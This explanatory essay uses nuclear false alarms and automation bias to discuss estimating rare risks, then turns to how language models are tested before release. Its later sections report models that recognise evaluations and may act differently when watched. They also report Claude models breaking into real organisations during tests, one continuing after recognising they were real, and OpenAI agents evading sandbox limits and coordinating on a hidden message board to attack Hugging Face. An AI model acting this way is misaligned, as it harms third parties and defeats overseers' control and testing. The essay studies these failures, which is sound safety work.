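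Petrov could not have launched missiles himself. The Soviet leadership would have made that decision, and they would also have heard from the radars. The claim that he prevented a nuclear war is therefore a guess about what frightened leaders would have done in a few minutes with a warning that an officer had marked as genuine. They had reason to be nervous, because earlier that month the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with the United States were terrible. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes a 2004 interview in which Petrov said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

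### How likely was an attack?

Nobody knows the real error rates of the Soviet satellites, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an American attack beginning in any given hour is one in a million, or a little under 1 per cent a year. Suppose also that the satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks and raise one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months.

In 100 million such hours there would be 100 attacks, of which the satellites would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

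$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but 99 per cent of its alarms are false because attacks are so much rarer than faults.

Petrov also knew that the alarm showed only five missiles. Suppose that a fault is 50 times as likely as a real first strike to show so few missiles. The odds of 99 to 10,000 then become 99 to 500,000, and the chance of an attack falls to about 0.02 per cent.

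These results depend heavily on the base rate. The same alarm means something very different if war already seems likely:

| Chance of an attack in that hour, before the alarm | After an alarm | After an alarm showing only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 67% |

In 1983 the top row was not obviously the right one. *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) reports that a secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. A Soviet leader who believed that the Americans were preparing a first strike could have started from 1 in 1,000, done the arithmetic correctly and still reached a risk estimate hundreds of times higher than someone who started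 from the top row. Neither could have learned the correct starting figure from past attacks, because there had been none.

The factor of 50 is also a judgement. Soviet planners worried about a strike aimed at their leadership, which might have needed only a few missiles. If a fault were only 5 times as likely as a real attack to produce a warning of five missiles, the 17 per cent in the table would become 66 per cent.

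The four later reports were much weaker evidence of an attack than they seemed, because they came from the same satellite as the first, and sunlight that causes one false alarm can cause another a minute later. If they had been independent of the first, just one of them would have raised the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, ignoring the small number of missiles.

A different kind of sensor is much more useful. Suppose the radars would have detected 95 per cent of real attacks by a certain time. If they show nothing by then, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 20, so even the 17 per cent in the table drops to 1 per cent. Waiting for the radars was a good way to reduce the uncertainty, but it used up time the leadership would have needed if the attack had been real.

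When a sensor detects nothing, that is reassuring only about the places it can observe. In 1995, Russian warning staff detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) explains that Russia's leaders had reliable information that nobody had launched land-based missiles at them, but their satellites could not reliably detect launches from submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific.

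### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American records show how another country's staff handled the same problem. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that ran the missile warning system, sent its assessments to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to command posts at and near Washington. On four occasions in seven months, screens showed attacks that were not happening:

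| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Test data in the live system | Under 6 minutes until staff ruled it out |
| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at one post, 9,000 at another | Faulty component | 6 seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Same component | 32 minutes until the emergency conference ended |
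| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at one post, 6 at another | Same component | 17 minutes until bomber crews stood down |

In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that the November alarm came from a simulated attack that had got into the live display. The U.S. Space Force says the test was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the data crossed over from a software test in a way nobody could explain, so the many accounts that blame someone for loading the wrong tape are a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault.

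Petrov's argument from the number of missiles would have led to the wrong conclusion that day. The display showed what a real all-out attack would look like, with missiles heading for command centres, bombers and missile silos, as Wright (2015) describes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The staff avoided the mistake because they had data straight from the sensors, and within a minute they had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing.

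Accounts differ on some details. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to rule out an attack, rather than under six. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) says the bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown wrote his memo closer to the event, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

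A worn-out 46-cent circuit caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and the circuit started replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed clear. Its staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts, so the fault in their own equipment was hidden from them.

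*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the response on 3 June. The Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and ordered its bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers. Three days later, the error came back while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the crews started their engines again.

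The two senators who wrote the report for the Senate's Armed Services Committee called starting the engines prudent. That seems right even if the chance of an attack was only 1 per cent. Launching a missile should require far stronger evidence, because nobody can recall a missile, whereas a crew can shut down an engine.

The senators' figures also show that possible threats were common. In the 18 months to June 1980, staff held 147 conferences, about one every four days, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms escalated to a second level, which involved more senior officials. Only one of those four involved real missiles, which a Soviet submarine crew had launched in training. No alarm reached the final level, a conference that includes the president. Three false alarms at the second level in about 13,000 hours is a somewhat higher rate than the 1 in 10,000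 in the worked example.

One false alarm reached President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. His military assistant woke him at 3 a.m. to report a huge Soviet attack, then called back to say it was a false alarm a minute before Brzezinski was going to phone Carter. The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits a 3 a.m. call better.

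Hart and Goldwater said the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated what the machines produced. But they asked whether the same people could have coped with a real attack during the confusion. Brown had a similar worry, and told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials were too optimistic, because the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, when staff would have started from a higher estimate of the chance of war.

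Besides relying on its staff, the military changed the system. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), it spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. It also gave NORAD a display of its own outgoing messages and stopped using blank warnings to test the lines. Previously, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Under the new rules, he usually had to compare NORAD's figures with those from the sensors first.

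### The Patriot crews who believed the computer

Unlike the officer in 1983, American soldiers trusted a computer that was wrong during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot batteries hit both aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery can fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, a person had to approve the shot and did so even though the computer had misidentified the target. Army guidance made automatic firing the default because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and did not exercise judgement. Crews had also learned to react quickly and trust the system,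 which had been successful in the 1991 Gulf War.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, sometimes when other evidence contradicts it. Someone may follow a wrong instruction from the system, as the Patriot crews did, or fail to act because it gave no alert, like a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving safely.

A crew has good reason to trust its warning system, since ignoring every warning would soon get it killed. Trust becomes a bias when the crew gives a warning more weight than its reliability and the base rate justify. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a battery's radar detects 10 enemy missiles and 40,000 friendly flights during a campaign. The system identifies every missile correctly but also mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It will give 10 correct warnings and 4 false ones. A crew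 whose drills contained almost nothing but enemy missiles would expect nearly all the warnings to be correct.

The Patriot crews were also in a harder position than Petrov. He had several minutes and a specific reason to doubt the warning, while they might have had only seconds before a real missile killed them. If the chance of an attack is the same, someone with less time and more to lose from waiting may reasonably act sooner.

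Teaching people to distrust machines does not solve the problem either. The US Navy trained crews of its similar Aegis system to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend, so they probably already thought the risk was high and interpreted the screen to fit that belief.

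### What the absence of accidental nuclear war shows

Early warning systems have produced false alarms since at least 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported echoes from the moon as a missile attack. None of these false alarms has started a nuclear war. If the risk of such a war has been constant, 66 years without one are compatible with a risk of up to about 4.5 per cent a year, by the rule of three.

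The record provides even less information about the danger of each serious alarm. The five alarms of November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980, 1983 and 1995 all passed without a war. If each had a 45 per cent chance of leading to one, all five would pass safely about 5 per cent of the time (0.55 to the power 5), so 45 per cent is the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. As with the shuttle's safe flights, a lower estimate requires evidence beyond the record, in this case knowledge of the safeguards and the people.

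Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survival can also mislead us about risk. A catastrophe that kills everybody leaves no one to record it, so survivors' histories will contain too few events of the kind that usually leave no survivors. Anyone who estimates the risk by counting such events will get a figure that is too low.

Imagine 1,000 dangerous worlds where the chance of a nuclear war over some period is 50 per cent, and 1,000 safer ones where it is 10 per cent. In both groups, nine wars in ten kill everyone:

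| | Wars | Worlds with nobody left | Survivors who remember a war | Survivors who remember none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dangerous worlds | 500 | 450 | 50 worlds | 500 worlds |
| 1,000 safer worlds | 100 | 90 | 10 worlds | 900 worlds |

In the dangerous group, people survive in 550 worlds, and only 50 of those, or 9 per cent, have had a war. A historian who could visit all 550 and count the wars would put the risk at 9 per cent when it was really 50. If $P$ is the true chance of the event and $Q$ is the chance that it kills everyone, the share of surviving worlds that have experienced it is

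$$\frac{P(1-Q)}{1-PQ}$$

This is less than $P$ if $Q$ is above zero and $P$ is between 0 and 1. It approaches zero as $Q$ approaches 1.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the conclusion, denying that the missing histories bias our estimates of catastrophic risk in the way that survivorship bias would. The example shows why one might agree with him that no correction is needed. If you live in one of the 2,000 worlds, don't know which kind it is, and remember no war, the chance that yours is safer is 64 per cent, because 900 of the 1,400 worlds where people remember no war are safer ones. The ordinary calculation, which ignores missing observers, gives the same result. A safer world avoids war 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 50 per cent, so the chance is 90/(90 + 50), or 64 per cent.

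The answer changes only if you treat your survival as certain from the start and ask how often survivors in each kind of world remember no war. Survivors remember no war in 99 per cent of the safer worlds that have survivors and 91 per cent of the dangerous ones, so the chance that your world is safe is just 52 per cent. People disagree about whether your own survival counts as evidence. Those who think it doesn't point out that you could not have observed anything else, while those who think it does reply that survival is still more likely in a safer world. Jessica Taylor (2023) also rejects the anthropic shadow, in a post on competing rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

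The critics seem to have the better argument. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of many marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Ćirković and his colleagues are still right that counting disasters in survivors' histories underestimates their rate.

For nuclear war the distortion may be small, because a war in 1983 would probably have left survivors to write about it. If only one war in ten killed everyone, 47 per cent of the surviving dangerous worlds would have had a war, close to the true figure of 50 per cent. The short record is a bigger problem for the estimate than the absence of observers from worlds where everyone died.

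### Why Petrov's case cannot settle who should decide

Petrov became famous because he was right. If he had dismissed a real attack, he would be remembered very differently, if at all. Officers who dismissed less dramatic false alarms are mostly unknown. The famous cases are therefore a selected sample and cannot show how often an officer's judgement is better than a computer's.

Adding the forgotten cases would not be enough to show how well officers judge warnings. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so every officer who dismissed a warning of one has been right, and an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have a perfect record. The 147 American conferences show that people can recognise false alarms, but nobody has measured how often they would recognise a real attack. Exercises can provide some evidence, though people may behave differently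 when they know nothing is at stake.

Governments have nevertheless promised to keep people in control, and there are good reasons to do so even without such a comparison. A person can notice evidence that the designers did not anticipate and can wait when the rules require action. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia has not joined either statement, and both are political commitments rather than treaties with inspections.

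The 2022 commitment is broader because it covers the information that leaders receive. Petrov worked at that stage, and a president who is awake and in control can still be badly misled by a warning that software has already assessed. Even so, a system with a person in it can provide little protection. The Soviet Union's later Perimeter system could have left the launch to a few officers in a bunker if they had lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions. The Patriot crews also had the authority to say no. The American staff in 1979 and 1980 had something more useful as well, a separate view of what the satellites and radars were detecting.

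## Language models: what tests before release miss

Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude that write text in reply to a prompt. Their developers can run many tests before release, whereas officers who judged missile warnings had no real attack to learn from. But users will send the released model far more prompts than any test contains. The model's output is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one.

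The true risk here is the long-run share of answers in ordinary use that are harmful. For the 2026 incidents, it is what investigators later found to have happened.

### A clean test and a daily failure

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while released models answer billions a day. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each, has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no harmful answers. If the released model gives a billion answers a day, about 1,000 of them will be harmful. Even at a million answers a day, the chance of at least one harmful answer on a given day is 63 per cent.

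By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 answers that finds none harmful cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of 3 million harmful answers in a billion. Lowering that bound to 1,000 in a billion would take 3 million answers, all harmless, and a person or a program would have to check each one.

### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by estimating each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Two prompts may both get a harmless answer in the test, even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful answer and the other a 1 in a billion chance.

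The direct way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer is to send the same prompt many times and count the harmful answers. When the probability is tiny, this takes a very large number of samples, so in most of their experiments the researchers chose one specific harmful sentence and computed the probability that the model would write it. This is quick, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words.

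The next step is to see how the largest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. The researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the tiny values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the highest values in large samples follow one of a few standard patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. In that case, if $S$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

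$$\ln S = a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, they set $S = 1/n$, read the matching score off the line and convert it back to a probability.

The line has a simple meaning if one writes each probability as a power of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst has 10⁻⁴. The tenth-worst shows what to expect from the worst of 100 prompts, so ten times as many prompts shrank the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten:

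| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A test with one answer per prompt would almost certainly have found nothing wrong with this model. (The example uses two points where the real method uses ten.)

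The researchers also use the same line to forecast how many prompts exceed a given danger level and the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is harmful. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous, because many small chances add up.

### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using requests for information about 19 chemical and biological hazards. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each hazard. The researchers split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for real use.

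The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts. Those that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time.

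The simpler method used for comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores. Its average error for the worst prompt was 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Ordinary prompts make up most of the sample, so they determine the shape of the curve, but they reveal little about the worst prompts. More data made the simpler method worse at forecasting how many prompts exceed a danger level, as one would expect if the bell curve is the wrong model and the problem is not just a lack of data. Its error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, while the new method's fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76.

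The new method's advantage was smaller in a second experiment, which used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off. The researchers varied the instructions that set the model's role. When none of the tested instructions had made the bad option the more likely one, the new method's forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average and the simpler method's by 18.

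The method can fail because one odd prompt can tilt a line fitted to only ten values, or because a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. It also requires the test prompts to come from the same source as those in use, but people trying to misuse a model change their prompts when one fails. The researchers checked extrapolations only up to a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a factor of a million, and nobody has data for that range, just as nobody had data for the shuttle's seals at 31°F.

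### Making rare answers common

Later work measures the rare answers themselves more efficiently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how much harmful behaviour is missed when each request is tested only once. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked once, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B when asked once but responded harmfully to fewer of the requests over 10,000 tries, so testing each request once can also miss a difference in safety between two models.

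To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, they use *importance sampling*, the same idea that lets engineers simulate near-collisions more often than they happen. They create a less safe version of the model, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If $q(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ from the altered version, $p(x)$ its probability from the original, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

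$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives one half the time. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered version are then harmful. If each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, the total is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful ones about 95 per cent of the time. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

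This method gives the risk for one fixed prompt and assumes nothing about which prompts people send. The exact wording matters because harmless-looking changes to it moved the probability by several powers of ten. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of extreme behaviour from the model's replies alone. They generate artificial prompts from random numbers, keep those that produce the most extreme replies, create variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeat. If they keep the most extreme tenth three times, and 30 per cent of the last group cross the danger line, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. As few as 200 replies can be enough. They tested ten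 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but measured only excessively long replies and, in the open models, repetition. The method is better for comparing models than for predicting harm, because the result depends on how they generate the prompts. They warn against reading the probability as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Which estimate is best depends partly on the consequences of overestimating or underestimating the risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods that search for dangerous inputs often found none and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Another method rarely gave an estimate of zero but tended to overestimate. It scored better than the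 others when underestimates were penalized heavily, and worse when both errors were penalized about equally.

The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference for rare events. Under squared error, on which the Brier score is based, a tenfold overestimate costs 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate. One alternative they discuss charges an estimate $p$ of a true probability $q$

$$\ln\frac{p}{q} + \frac{q}{p} - 1$$

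which is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. An estimate of zero costs an infinite amount, so Parulekar and Liu propose a version with a finite limit. Both rules reward an honest estimate, but a developer who uses the first to choose between methods will favour those that miss rare harms.

### Replaying real conversations

The remaining problem is finding prompts that resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's solution. The company takes recent conversations with its current model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts how often the new answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader checks real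 conversations with the new model, so the company can compare the predicted rates with the observed ones.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises a study of about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. According to this summary, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. The usual test covers only some of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour; across all 20, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

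Those percentages overstate how well the simulation predicts, because the researchers selected the cases by outcome, and nobody knows before a release which misbehaviours will change by half. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation predicted better than assuming that nothing would change, but its average score was no better. So much of the time, a developer could have done as well by reusing the last model's rates. The simulation is worth running for the cases where something does change. It would have revealed the one new misbehaviour that OpenAI found in this period, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

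The same misbehaviour produced the largest error. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated system and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The forecasts assume that people will use the new model as they used the old one. They also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies build on the model, so they describe only part of its use. And because the same grader produces both the forecast and the result, a grader that misses half of all lies will halve both figures and leave the forecast looking accurate. (A bail algorithm trained and checked on arrests has the same weakness.)

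Tests before release still cannot reliably detect rare harms. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, but a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

### When a model recognises a test

More samples correct none of these estimates if the model behaves differently in tests, like the drivers who gave the motorcycle more room when an examiner was behind it. Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell the difference, in three ways:

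| Measure | Real conversations | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked whether a conversation is a test, says yes | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning states that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The reasoning considers how someone will check or score the answer | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The first row covers every kind of standard test they tried, including mathematics and programming. The other two rows cover tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The replayed conversations were much closer to real ones. The copy classified 5.1 per cent of them as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

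Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1 per cent of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. In ordinary use, the harmful rate would be about 0.95 per cent. In a standard test, the model would classify at least 98.9 per cent of the conversations as tests, so the measured rate would be at most 0.011 per cent. The true rate would then be at least 86 times the estimate. Replaying real conversations would give an estimate close to the true rate.

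Nothing in the table shows that GPT-5.2 behaves like this. The first row measures what a copy can work out when asked, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, not what the model notices while answering. A model that notices a test may also still give the same answer. The other rows are more worrying, because the monitors judged that this kind of reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in the replayed conversations. The monitors can catch only what the model writes down, so the true rates may be higher. These figures also cover only one model, and a later one may be better at spotting a replay.

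### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The test instructions told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests, Claude did have access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

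The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed one, and stopped all such tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to a break-in, four of them at the same organisation. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything either.

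Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If staff had read 1,000 of these runs at random, they would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have had to read about 55,000. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been far easier. Before July, Anthropic estimated the risk as low because it believed the machines could not, and a lack of complaints from outside seemed to support this belief.

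The three models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says this may be a sign that newer models behave better, but that three incidents are too few to be confident.

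### The signs before the Hugging Face attack

In OpenAI's case, staff had seen warning signs and misjudged them. The company was testing *agents*, models that work through long tasks by using other software, on their ability to exploit security flaws. Over several days in July 2026, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*:

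| Date | What people at OpenAI saw or did | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | How significant this was; the people who led the response in July were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to agents using the board and let the test continue | The agents would attack another company two weeks later |
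| 5–8 July | A security team repaired the system that the agents had overloaded, and testing resumed | By 8 July the agents had a new board and internet access again |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected | OpenAI's own agents had broken in on 11 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials | Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that the two incidents were one |

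On 20 July, OpenAI recognised its part in the attack, a week after the main break-in ended and four days after the victim had announced it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, until outside investigators found that roughly 700 had taken part and about 1,200 had used the message board.

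Axios quotes OpenAI's own report as saying that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". A fair judgment of the staff's decision on 27 June would require knowing how many similar alerts had come to nothing. But this alert concerned behaviour that the test was supposed to make impossible, just as hot gas was never supposed to reach the shuttle's seals, and a working explanation of how the behaviour happened is not evidence that it is safe.

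Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues would not have covered this attack. They calculate the combined risk by treating every answer as a separate draw, but these agents shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others could do. The danger was also concentrated in unusual tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could not find an answer legitimately kept looking for other ways to get it.

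### Tests with the safeguards off

Tests can also overestimate the risk of ordinary use. Both companies ran their hacking tests with fewer safeguards than customers get, to find out what the models could do. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

Suppose a model without safeguards complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests in tests, and a filter on the released version blocks 95 per cent of those answers. Users of the released version then get answers to 0.1 per cent of harmful requests, so the test figure is 20 times too high. The test figure still applies to anyone who has stolen the model or found a way round the filter. The risk without a filter was also the relevant one for the organisations that Claude broke into, because their risk came from the tests themselves.

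The choice of prompts can have the same effect. The 74 per cent figure for Llama-3.1-8B applies to people who make a harmful request 10,000 times, which few do. A collection of prompts that caused trouble before is like the insurer's file, which includes every collision but few uneventful lane changes. Such prompts show where a model is weak, but not how often an ordinary user will encounter that weakness.

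Overestimating risk can lead developers to make a model refuse too much, which may cause harm that the test doesn't measure. Business Standard reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would score well on a test of refusals, but a person in distress may need a sympathetic reply and directions to help. Anthropic also warns that single-question tests can underestimate risk, because a model may refuse at first and then comply after several follow-ups.

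### The developer, the estimate or the outsider

For misbehaviour that is fairly common in ordinary conversation, an automated estimate deserves the most weight, because nobody can read a million conversations and OpenAI checked its forecasts against what happened after release. The previous model's rates are a sensible starting point. A large change predicted by the simulation is a reason to investigate before release, but not to accept the new figure, because an error in the simulation can produce the same result.

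Developers know things that no automated estimate includes, such as which safeguards customers will get and whether a test machine is cut off from the internet. They also have better data: when Williams and colleagues replayed recent private conversations, the average error was a factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for old public ones, which outsiders can also use. But a developer's judgement that a strange event is harmless should carry less weight. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a test did not need to stop, and Anthropic's staff did not check an assumption until another company's accident prompted them to.

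Outside evaluators can add most here, if they have access. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days between them on the company's premises, and their findings, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, corrected the number of agents involved. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions from the report, except where they note it. However, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The warnings of May and June, which are the best evidence about how OpenAI estimates risk, fell outside that period. Anthropic was discussing a broader review with METR, with access to all the transcripts.

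Outsiders are not necessarily better at predicting such events. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators describes the attack as a major warning that might be the last. Outsiders' advantage is that they have less reason to explain an incident away and can ask about records the company has not thought to check.

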